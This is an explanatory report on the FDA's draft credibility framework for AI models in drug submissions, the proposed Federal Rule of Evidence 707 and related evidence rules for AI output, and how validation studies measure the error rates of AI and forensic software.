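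Development data include training data and tuning data. Developers use tuning data to compare a few trained versions of a model and adjust their settings. Some machine-learning specialists call this step "validation", but the FDA sensibly avoids the word here because a judge or drug reviewer might take it to mean that somebody had tested the final model.

The test data must be independent of the development data because a model may do well on cases effectively used to develop it. The FDA suggests using data from a different clinical trial or health system, or from different batches of a product. The company should justify any overlap. It should also explain how it established the correct answers in the test data and how accurate that method was, and show that the test data resemble the cases the model will be used on.

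If a person will review the model's output, the FDA wants the company to test the person and the model working together. A company could try to lower a model's influence, and so its risk rating, by having a doctor approve each result, but if the doctor nearly always agrees, the model's output still determines the decision. Testing the two together would show whether the doctor catches any of the model's mistakes.

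The company then carries out the plan and writes a credibility assessment report. It might include the report in its submission, or keep it and show it to the FDA on request, for instance during an inspection. FDA staff may therefore never read the reports for some models. The agency wants to agree beforehand on which of these the company will do.

If the company or the FDA finds the evidence inadequate, the company has several options. For Drug A, it could reduce the model's influence by adding a blood test a few hours after the dose and sending home only participants who pass both. It could test the model more rigorously or train it on more data. It could add safeguards, such as a nurse who visits each participant at home, or switch to another type of model. If none of these is enough, it has to narrow or abandon the context of use and go back to keeping some or all participants in the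 clinic.

### Models that stay in use

Most AI evidence in a drug submission comes from a model that the company ran at one point in time, on data it then locked. If the model was credible for that analysis, later changes to it do not alter the result. But some models stay in use for years, especially in factories. For these, the FDA recommends life cycle maintenance, which means planned activities to check that a model remains suitable for its context of use.

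An AI system's performance can drift even if no one changes the software. If Drug B's manufacturer bought vials with slightly darker glass, the images would differ from those in the system's training data, and it might misjudge the fill level. Some models also change as they continue to learn from new data, and a company can update a model itself. The FDA wants companies to monitor performance throughout a model's use, decide in advance how often to do so and what result would trigger retesting, and repeat parts of the credibility plan after a significant change. The level of oversight should again match the risk.

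The manufacturer would keep the detailed maintenance plan at the factory, where inspectors could see it, and put a summary in its application to sell the drug. If a change affects a model's performance, the company should report it to the FDA under the existing rules on changes after approval. The company can also agree with the agency in advance on changes it may make without asking first.

### Talking to the FDA early

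The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss their plans with it in advance. A company would bring at least its question, context of use, risk rating and proposed tests, and could supply details later. It can request a formal meeting about a particular drug or use one of several specialised programmes, including some for AI in manufacturing, trial design and monitoring side effects. Developers who want the FDA to accept a tool for use in many companies' trials, as it did with AIM-NASH, can apply to a separate qualification programme.

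Talking to the FDA early helps a company because testing is expensive and the draft sets no numerical thresholds. These conversations take FDA staff time, and over 1,000 submissions have already included AI. The agency acknowledges that it has no established meeting for some uses, such as processing reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. For those uses, it says companies may complete all the steps without consulting it and keep the documents for inspectors.

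### Criticism of the draft

When the FDA published the draft, it asked whether the framework matched industry's experience and whether companies had enough ways to consult the agency (Craven, 2025, *AI in drug development*). Adam Petrich of QuantHealth, which sells an AI simulator of clinical trials, told PharmaVoice that such a document would never bring "enormous amounts of clarity", but he called it a step in the right direction.

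In *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*, Al-Faruque (2025) reported that commenters wanted the FDA to explain how responsibility is divided between a drug company and an outside AI supplier. They also asked about generative AI, labelling, the meaning of some terms, risk assessment, and when and how to approach the agency.

The FDA asks a company that builds on an existing model to identify the model's training data and explain how its developer built it. A drug company that adapts a commercial language model usually can't do this, because the developers of such models seldom disclose their training data in detail. The draft has no separate advice for this situation. The company could still test the adapted model thoroughly on its own data, which might satisfy the FDA for a low-risk use. For a high-risk use, the agency may request everything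 on its list, and the company would depend on a supplier with little reason to cooperate.

The FDA has answered only in general terms. In June 2026 Saha said the agency had "heard loud and clear" that companies wanted practical examples. The Drug A and Drug B examples stop at the risk rating, so neither shows a finished credibility plan or what evidence would be enough. The FDA correctly explains that the right tests depend on details an invented example can't capture, but a worked plan with invented numbers would still show companies roughly how much testing the FDA expects for a high-risk model.

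Industry groups have started to offer their own advice. Eglovitch (2026), in another *DIA* article, describes a guide to AI that more than 20 experts wrote for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering. One of the guide's advocates called it the "how-to layer" for the regulators' principles.

The seven steps apply to companies, not to the AI tools that FDA staff use. Since 2025 the agency has had Elsa, a language model that helps employees write and summarise reports. If a reviewer relied on Elsa's incorrect summary of a credibility report, the company could get a bad decision despite having done everything right. At a meeting covered by RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, industry speakers discussed problems from the agency's internal use of AI, as well as those in companies' submissions.

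### Is the guidance final?

The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, when Saha said the agency was working through more than 1,400 comments and intended to finalise it. Drug Discovery News' *FDA’s action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending that summer, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final version since. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that in July CDER added another AI document to its plans for the year, on checking the software of AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical studies, though it is not obliged to follow those plans.

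Meanwhile the FDA has lost much of its leadership. Marty Makary, a strong advocate of AI, resigned as commissioner in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner replaced him as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In November the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination as permanent commissioner (KSBY, 2026, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*). Some analysts now expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

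The agency's chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have also left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as CDER's contact for questions, has since moved to the private sector. She told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads and governs AI work across the agency.

It's hard to tell whether the turnover has delayed the guidance. Working through 1,400 comments would take a long time under any commissioner, and a month after Makary resigned, Saha said the work was continuing. Diamantas said AI remained a top priority. But senior officials will probably have to approve a final version, and an acting commissioner may be reluctant to commit the agency on a contested question.

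On 29 September 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The FDA (2026) said it would use the new term in new public documents from 16 November. The order defines SI by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technologies.

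Existing guidance remains in effect as written, and the FDA will change the wording when it next substantively revises it, so the final version of this guidance will probably refer to SI models. The new wording adds no requirements for companies. It could mislead, though, because "superintelligence" normally means an AI far more capable than people, while the FDA's usage would include the system that checks Drug B's vials. The FDA (2026) describes a regulatory framework for SI as a key priority on its renamed website for the subject.

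### How Europe's approach compares

The European Medicines Agency adopted a reflection paper on AI in September 2024, four months before the FDA's draft. Reflection papers set out the agency's current thinking without creating rules. The paper covers the whole life of a medicine, including the two uses that the FDA left out. It treats drug discovery as generally low-risk, because a poor model mostly hurts the company, but applies stricter principles if the results become part of the evidence that regulators review. Companies may use language models to draft or translate product information under close human supervision, and should check the text for hallucinations.

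The FDA combines influence and consequence into a single risk rating, while the European agency asks whether a use carries high patient risk, high regulatory impact, or both. Drug A's model would carry high patient risk because a mistake could kill a participant. A model that measures the main result of a decisive trial might not endanger any participants, but it could have high regulatory impact because approval might depend on its output. Under the FDA's approach, a company would have to notice the risk to the approval decision when it rated the consequence of a wrong answer.

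The European agency also takes firmer positions on models than the FDA. It prefers interpretable models, and expects a company that uses an opaque one to show that interpretable alternatives perform worse. It does not accept models that continue to learn during a decisive trial, but it allows more flexibility when companies use AI to classify reports of side effects after a drug is approved. The FDA leaves these choices to the company and its reviewers, but expects evidence in proportion to the risk.

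The two agencies released ten joint principles for AI in drug development on 14 January 2026. The FDA (2026) said they apply to evidence from every phase of a drug's life. They call for a human-centred design, a risk-based approach, adherence to standards, a clear context of use, multidisciplinary expertise, good data governance, sound model development, performance assessment, life cycle management and clear information for users. Ropes & Gray's *Black boxes, white coats and red tape* (2026) notes that the principles concern the performance of complete systems, which fits the FDA's advice to test a model together with the people who use it.

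The agencies therefore agree on the importance of the context of use and the life cycle, but their ten short principles do not settle how much evidence is enough. According to RAPS's *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles*, the agencies meant the principles to identify areas for further work, such as research, education and shared standards. Abdoo has said he wants AI evidence to be easier to use in several countries without becoming less rigorous. For now, a company with an opaque model could persuade the FDA with strong test results and still have to explain to the European agency why a simpler model would not be adequate.

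## How US courts decide whether AI output may go to a jury

A drug company can ask the FDA what evidence it wants before testing an AI model, but a litigant in a US court usually learns whether its evidence is admissible only when the other side objects and the judge rules, often shortly before trial. Depending on the court, the judge may apply the Frye test, which some states still use, or Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993).

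An imaginary case helps to compare them. A camera films a shop robbery, and a detective feeds a still from the footage into a face recognition program. The program compares it with a million driving licence photographs and ranks the defendant's first. The prosecutor wants the jury to hear about the match.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In 1923 James Frye, who was appealing a murder conviction, argued that the jury should have heard from an expert who had given him an early lie-detector test. A federal appeals court disagreed because the test had not gained general acceptance among specialists in its field. Most American courts later adopted general acceptance as their standard, and New York and Washington State still use it.

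To get the face match admitted under Frye, the prosecutor would have to show that the relevant specialists accept the technique. The outcome depends largely on how the judge describes the technique and which specialists the judge counts as relevant. Computer scientists generally accept that machine-learning programs can compare faces. Forensic examiners might accept a match as a lead for detectives, but not as proof of who appears in a dark, blurry image. The error rate is also not a direct factor under Frye, so a judge might admit results from a popular but inaccurate program and exclude those from an accurate new one that few specialists have studied.

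In *Daubert*, two families blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The appeals court rejected the families' experts partly because their reanalyses of earlier studies were unpublished. The Supreme Court decided that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye* in federal courts, and that judges must assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is valid and fits the facts of the case. It suggested five considerations, now known as the *Daubert* factors.

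| Factor | What the judge would ask about the face match |
|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone run the program on images of people whose identities they already knew? |
| Peer review | Have independent specialists read and criticised those tests? |
| Error rate | How often does the program pick the wrong person from images as poor as this one? |
| Standards | Did the detective follow a fixed procedure for choosing the image and deciding what counts as a match? |
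| General acceptance | Do specialists accept the program for identifying a person, or only for suggesting leads? |

No factor is required, so a judge could admit the match even if nobody had published a study of the program, as long as there was other strong evidence of its accuracy. This makes Daubert more flexible than Frye, but harder to apply, because a judge without technical training has to understand the tests.

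Rule 702 now contains the federal standard in its own words. Since the 2023 amendment, a party that calls an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

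The 2023 amendment reworded the last requirement to discourage experts from claiming more than their methods support. Suppose the prosecutor in a robbery case calls a face recognition specialist, and tests show that the program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches. The specialist could testify that the defendant is one of several people in the database who closely resemble the robber. To say that the program had identified him, the specialist would need tests of how often the top-ranked photograph is the right one, including in searches where the robber's photograph is not in the database.

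### The witness who pressed the button

Suppose the prosecutor calls the detective instead. Rule 702 covers "a witness who is qualified as an expert", but the detective claims no expertise in face recognition and only reports what appeared on the screen.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers this a gap. An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, but the rule does not clearly apply to someone who only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A judge could still exclude the match under Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, or under Rule 403, which covers evidence that is much more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. But the prosecutor could answer the Rule 701 objection by arguing that the detective is not giving an opinion, and another judge might agree.

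The prosecutor may not need the detective to testify, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate the output of an electronic process with a written certificate from a qualified person. The certificate settles only whether the printout is what the prosecutor says it is, so the other side can still object that the output is unreliable.

Rule 901(b)(9) adds to the confusion by allowing a party to authenticate an item with evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". Accuracy is a question of reliability, but authentication requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the point. A judge might be satisfied if the detective testified that the police have used the program for years and found it accurate. The store detective who vouched for the shop's tills in 1993 satisfied England's section 69 in much the same way.

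For this reason, the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the Committee as its Reporter, agreed that accuracy does not belong in an authentication rule, but worried that repeal would make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines such as electric scales.

An essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, checks this concern against federal court opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026. It found 19 that discussed authentication under the rule, and the party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Almost all involved phones, computers, GPS trackers and similar devices, and none involved scales. Repeal might therefore cause little disruption. However, the count doesn't show how often lawyers rely on the rule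 for routine readings, because judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody disputes.

Some judges in the sample demanded evidence of accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a delivery truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address whether the tracking system was accurate. The Committee has left Rule 901(b)(9) unchanged for now. In its draft note to Rule 707, the Committee explains that AI evidence that meets the reliability standard automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but that satisfying this rule is not enough to show reliability.

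### Rule 707 as the Committee first published it

The Committee began studying AI in October 2023. A year later one of its members, Judge Richard Sullivan, said there might soon be no witness able to explain how a machine had learned. According to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, he added that this would put the machine beyond "traditional Daubert analysis" without making it unreliable. The Committee decided to draft a new rule rather than amend Rule 702, which it had just changed and which applies to experts of every kind.

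The judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment on 15 August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held hearings on the draft rule on 15 and 29 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reports that lawyers at the first hearing were sceptical. The Committee had received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The agenda for the Committee's May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) gives a total of more than 70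 comments, which probably includes late submissions.

Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover emails and faxes, and that "simple scientific instruments" was too vague. Others wanted the rule to have its own standards. Written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that judges would have to translate vocabulary meant for human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". Capra answered that experts often present AI output themselves. With separate standards, the same face match would have to meet one test if a specialist described it and another if a detective did.

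Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to use AI output without an expert, so Capra drafted three versions for the Committee's meeting on 7 May 2026. One required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have meant that Rule 707 added almost nothing to Rule 702. The Committee preferred a compromise that ordinarily requires an expert to establish reliability but allows exceptions.

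### The May 2026 redraft, clause by clause

Clause (a) applies when a party offers "a product of artificial intelligence" without an expert witness and the evidence would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. That party must then establish Rule 702's four requirements, which the redraft states in full.

For the face match, the prosecutor would have to show that it helps the jury, perhaps because the footage is too poor for jurors to compare the faces themselves. The Committee's draft note suggests that judges assess whether the facts or data are sufficient by considering whether the training data represent the relevant population. The prosecutor would have difficulty meeting this requirement if the developer trained the program mostly on young white men and the defendant is an elderly black woman. The note suggests that judges assess the reliability of the method and its application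 by asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. Tests on passport photographs would do little to validate a match made from a ceiling camera still. The note also warns about "function creep", which means using a system for purposes its makers did not intend, such as treating a program that suggests leads as one that identifies culprits.

Clause (a) omits the words "more likely than not", which the 2023 amendment added to Rule 702. The Committee evidently intends the same standard, since its note refers to it and its proposed amendment to the general rule on admissibility would make it the default. But judges misread Rule 702 for years when the text didn't state the standard, so it would be safer to state it here too.

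The comparison with Rule 702 also leaves a gap for output that an ordinary witness could have given. Courts often let a police officer who knows a defendant identify him in a video without expert qualifications. A prosecutor could argue that a facial recognition program does the same thing, so its match would not be subject to Rule 702 if a person had made it. The better view is that the program compares measurements of a stranger's face, as a forensic examiner would, and the Committee uses facial recognition as an example of the problem it wants to solve. The prosecutor's argument would be harder to answer for a chatbot's summary of a conversation, because an ordinary witness can summarise one.

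Under clause (b), the proponent must ordinarily "provide an expert" who can explain why the AI system's output is reliable. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof of every requirement except helpfulness. The Committee gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate, but does not explain what would make a case exceptional. If good validation is enough, the exception could become common as testing improves. Otherwise, judges have to guess what else they need.

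Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised on the rule from the start, read "provide" as allowing an expert to give the judge a sworn written statement without testifying in person. The prosecutor could therefore use an expert to get the match admitted, then have only the detective describe it to the jury. The Committee acknowledges this could happen and suggests that the judge consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine is right.

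Clause (c) makes the evidence inadmissible unless the proponent gives the opponent reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair chance to respond. The opponent needs time to find an expert and to obtain test results and perhaps access to the program. The published version mentioned notice only in the accompanying note. Roth suggested excusing late notice for good cause, because defendants may not know before trial what they will need.

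Clause (d) replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for "facts that may be judicially noticed", meaning facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra's example was a distance on Google Maps, which courts already accept in this way. The clause exempts undisputed facts, such as the distance between two towns, but the Committee's note describes an exemption for AI processes whose reliability is beyond dispute. The difference could matter for face recognition, for example. No judge could take notice that the defendant is the man in the video, but a judge might someday take notice that a well-known face recognition program is reliable. On the note's reading, the program's matches would then escape the rule entirely.

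Clause (e) adopts the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The rule's label is clearly narrower than "machine-generated", but its reach may not be much narrower, since even a thermostat arguably makes decisions that influence a real environment for an objective set by people. The change might still exclude software like Horizon, which added up transactions by fixed rules and made no obvious predictions. "Machine-generated" would have covered Horizon, and the Horizon convictions suggest that excluding such software is a drawback of the narrower label.

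### Systems that nobody can explain

The Committee's draft note addresses systems whose results nobody can explain because the machine "has developed the ability to program itself", a loose description of how machine learning sets a model's parameters. The Committee advises that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method is reliable.

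One argument is that a party offering AI output as evidence should have to explain how the system reached it, because human experts who rely on experience must give a similar explanation. For example, a mechanic who testifies that a brake failed because of wear must explain how experience led to that conclusion.

If judges applied this advice strictly, they would exclude most modern face recognition evidence, because nobody can fully explain why such a program scored two particular faces as it did. But the Committee lets the proponent overcome this problem by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

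For most machine-learning systems, the exception would therefore decide whether the output is admitted. That is sensible, because the prosecutor's expert could describe the training data and report how many mistakes the program made when tested on thousands of poor-quality stills of known people. A judge would learn much more about accuracy from this than from a list of parameters. Judges also admit plenty of human evidence that nobody can fully explain, such as a witness's recognition of a familiar face.

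Validation measures average performance, however, and a case may be unusual in a way the tests did not cover. If the robber wore a surgical mask and the test subjects did not, the measured error rate might be irrelevant, and without an explanation of the result the expert could not tell whether the mask had affected it. The Committee's advice to look for validation in similar circumstances is therefore essential for opaque systems. The exception for these systems seems to require an expert in addition to the studies, although clause (b) would let studies replace an expert in exceptional circumstances. The Committee should say whether a party in those circumstances can use studies alone when the system is opaque.

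### Who wants the rule

The main disagreement is about what judges would do without Rule 707. If they now let the detective describe the match, the rule would keep unreliable evidence out, but if they already require an expert, it could give parties a new way to avoid calling one.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The federal public defenders agree. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, said a copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But she argued that an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who knows whom is doing an expert's work, so its output should meet the standard for expert testimony. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 on similar grounds.

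The Justice Department would prefer to have no rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem had not yet appeared in court and judges could already require experts under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also argued that many common forensic tools combine AI with other technology, which would make it unclear what the rule covers, and that judicial notice was too subjective to protect accepted tools.

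The Department offers most of the evidence in federal criminal cases, so the rule would burden its own lawyers and benefit the defenders' clients. The two sides' disagreement about whether the problem exists is still partly factual, but written opinions won't settle it, because there may be no ruling if defence lawyers do not object to an AI output, perhaps because they do not know that software produced it. The defenders' first-hand examples deserve more weight than the absence of case law. Rule 611 mainly concerns the questioning of witnesses, so a judge who used it to demand validation studies would be stretching it.

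The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, also opposed the published version, but out of concern that it would let in too much evidence. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), it applauded the rule's goals but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A party that would otherwise have hired an expert might read the rule as permission not to. The redraft largely meets this objection by normally requiring an expert, although its exception for "exceptional circumstances" leaves some of the risk.

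The redraft does not resolve a concern raised by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ asks whether the opposing side can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial if no expert is available for cross-examination. In the robbery case, the defence could present studies of the program's errors or call its own specialist. But the defendant would have to find and pay for that specialist, while the prosecutor's only witness would know nothing useful about the program. Requiring an expert at trial would solve this problem, but it would make simple, well-tested tools expensive to use.

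### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed dropping the link to expert testimony. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article. Bellin thinks the existing rules deal adequately with forgeries and with experts who use AI, but that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

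If the officer said that a neighbour had reached the same conclusion, the judge would normally exclude the remark as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so ChatGPT's conclusion falls outside the definition. Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI, though judges could still admit those that fit one of the many exceptions to the hearsay rule.

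The proposal has three advantages over Rule 707. It would cover a chatbot's summary of a conversation, whether or not a human's summary would count as expert testimony. Judges and lawyers already apply hearsay rules every day. And it would by default exclude the officer's ChatGPT testimony, which a jury should not hear.

The Committee thinks the hearsay rule fits AI output poorly because it relies on cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Excluding a neighbour's statement encourages the prosecutor to call the neighbour, whereas the prosecutor cannot call ChatGPT as a witness. However, excluding the output would still encourage the prosecutor to call an expert who can answer questions about the system. Hearsay law also has exceptions for speakers who cannot answer questions because they have died. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machines with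 absent human speakers because cross-examination cannot expose the flaws of either, and argues that evidence law gives litigants too few ways to challenge them. The Committee itself borrows from hearsay law in the draft note, where it suggests that an opponent could attack AI output by showing that the system had contradicted itself.

The hearsay exceptions are a bigger difficulty. Many depend on human psychology, such as the one for an "excited utterance", which courts admit because someone in shock has little opportunity to invent a story. The Haub Advocacy Blog points out that an AI system does not get startled. Other exceptions could admit AI output without any test of its accuracy. A bank might argue that its fraud-detection system's alerts are business records, which courts generally trust because companies need accurate records for their own work. But a company can routinely keep alerts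 that are often wrong, as the Post Office did with Horizon balances.

The residual exception fits best. It allows a judge to admit hearsay that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, after considering the circumstances and any supporting evidence, if no better evidence on the point is reasonably available. A judge could reasonably ask for validation studies before finding the face match trustworthy. The judge would then be conducting much the same inquiry as under Rule 707, but without the Committee's list of things to check. Bellin's definition would therefore be useful for catching casual chatbot testimony but would still need a reliability test like Rule 707's for technical output. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth had already criticised courts for forcing what machines convey into categories such as hearsay, although those courts had no rule that addressed machines directly.

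### The Boston meeting and where the proposal stands

In May the Committee unanimously agreed to keep working on the redraft instead of publishing it. It planned to discuss the redraft and draft Rule 901(c), which covers suspected deepfakes, with two panels of outside specialists in the autumn. AI experts would advise on how the technology is changing and how to define it, and civil and criminal lawyers would describe what they were seeing in court. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists the Boston meeting, held on 15 October 2026, as open to the public in person and online.

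The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about faked evidence as judges considered rule changes. Those warnings bear on Rule 901(c) more than on output like the face match, which a party openly presents as AI output. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI have held up the project, and that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. The Committee does not appear to have announced a vote to publish either rule or to abandon them.

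Delay matters because federal rulemaking is slow. After the Advisory Committee, a rule must go to the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The redraft differs enough from the published version that the Committee would have to invite comments again. The Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029. To meet that date, the Committee would probably have to recommend publication at its spring 2027 meeting.

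Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The wait will show this only if someone records how often parties offer AI output without an expert and what judges do about it. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed federal trial judges about deepfakes before the May meeting. A similar survey about output like the face match would help the Committee settle the argument between the Justice Department and the defenders.

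## Measuring how often an AI system is wrong

The judge in the robbery case needs to know how often the face recognition program gets searches like this one wrong. That number comes from a validation study, in which testers run the program on cases whose answers they already know and count its mistakes. The Committee could use a survey to find a different number, how often AI output reaches juries without an expert.

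### Designing the test

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, set out criteria for studies that measure how often a method is wrong. The council was reviewing forensic methods that compare features such as fingerprints, bullet marks and DNA. Most of these methods relied on human examiners, but the criteria also suit software because they concern how often a method gets the right answer, however it works.

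Testers need cases with known answers because mistakes in ordinary casework are seldom discovered. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the agency made one error in every 11 million cases. Examiners had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years, and the FBI knew of one mistake, so he was assuming that it had found every mistake. The FBI's own studies suggest an error rate of one in several hundred.

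Casework can reveal errors when a more accurate method is used to check the results. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) cited an FBI study of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope. DNA tests showed that 11% came from different people.

PCAST wanted test cases that resemble the real ones, samples from the relevant populations, and examiners who did not know the answers. It also wanted an analysis plan fixed in advance, testers with no stake in the outcome, open data, and studies by more than one group.

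A test can understate how often a system is wrong if the right answer is always among the choices. In some studies of firearms examiners, the choices always included the gun that fired each bullet, so an examiner could pick the closest match. PCAST found that such studies had understated false positives and inconclusive answers more than 100-fold. A face recognition test has the same flaw if every person in the test images is also in the database.

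Testers also have to decide how to count cases in which the system gives no answer. PCAST imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. A witness could report a 1% error rate, although every definite answer was wrong. Courts mostly hear about definite answers, so the error rate should be calculated from those.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% as the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For a reasonably large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

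| Tests without a mistake | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 tests with no errors, PCAST would have an expert tell the jury that the error rate could be as high as 3%, because "0%" would mislead them. The 3% is an upper bound, which means that a system with a higher error rate would pass all 100 tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate is probably that high.

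A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a system that makes one mistake in testing needs about 470 tests to show an error rate below 1%, while one that makes none needs 300. The false positive rate needs its own tests, using only cases where the right answer is no. The benefits agency that needed a false positive rate below about 0.6% would have to run its tool on about 500 honest claims without a false flag.

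These figures assume that the tests are independent, but even in a large set of tests, few may be. Photographs of 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs of strangers, for example. Each face appears in 999 of those pairs, so one man with a common sort of face could cause many of the errors. If the sample included nobody like him, the test would miss those errors. So 499,500 pairs may not be enough to establish a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

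### How software interprets mixed DNA

Forensic DNA software, which replaced human judgment that often failed, has had unusually close scrutiny. PCAST describes an experiment based on a real gang rape case. Two examiners who knew of testimony against a suspect had concluded that his DNA could be in a mixed sample. Researchers gave the same DNA results to 17 other experts without the background information. Only one agreed with the original examiners, and 12 excluded the suspect.

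A laboratory examines places in the genome where people differ. At each place a person has two versions, or alleles, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA and plots the alleles as peaks, whose heights reflect the amount of DNA. One person's sample shows one or two peaks at each place. A mixture of three people can show up to six, but alleles may overlap and copying can create false peaks. An allele from someone who left little DNA may also not appear, which analysts call dropout.

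Probabilistic genotyping programs, of which TrueAllele and STRmix are the most widely used, handle this uncertainty by calculating a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed peaks if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown person contributed instead.

A simplified example shows how much the result depends on the program's assumptions. At one place in the DNA, two tall peaks come from the victim's alleles, and a small extra peak does not. The allele that produces the small peak makes up 10% of the copies in the population. The suspect has that allele and another that does not appear, so if he contributed DNA, the other one dropped out. Suppose the program assigns that a 30% chance.

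An unknown contributor might have two copies of the visible allele (probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01), or one copy and a different allele that dropped out (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.054). If we ignore alleles hidden under the victim's peaks, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.064, or about 4.7, which favours the prosecution. If the program uses a 1% chance of dropout instead of 30%, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.0118, or about 0.85, which slightly favours the defence. The program multiplies the ratios from all the places it examines, so small differences in assumptions can lead to large differences in the combined ratio.

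Software that calculates likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures is awkward to test, because testers know who contributed to a sample but not what the right ratio is. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio.

Testers can still check whether the program's ratios are too high. If the ratios are correct, a result with a ratio of at least 1,000 is at least 1,000 times as probable for a contributor as for a non-contributor. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 for a contributor, so they add up to at most 1/1,000 for a non-contributor. If more than about one in 1,000 known non-contributors gets a ratio that high, the program is overstating the evidence.

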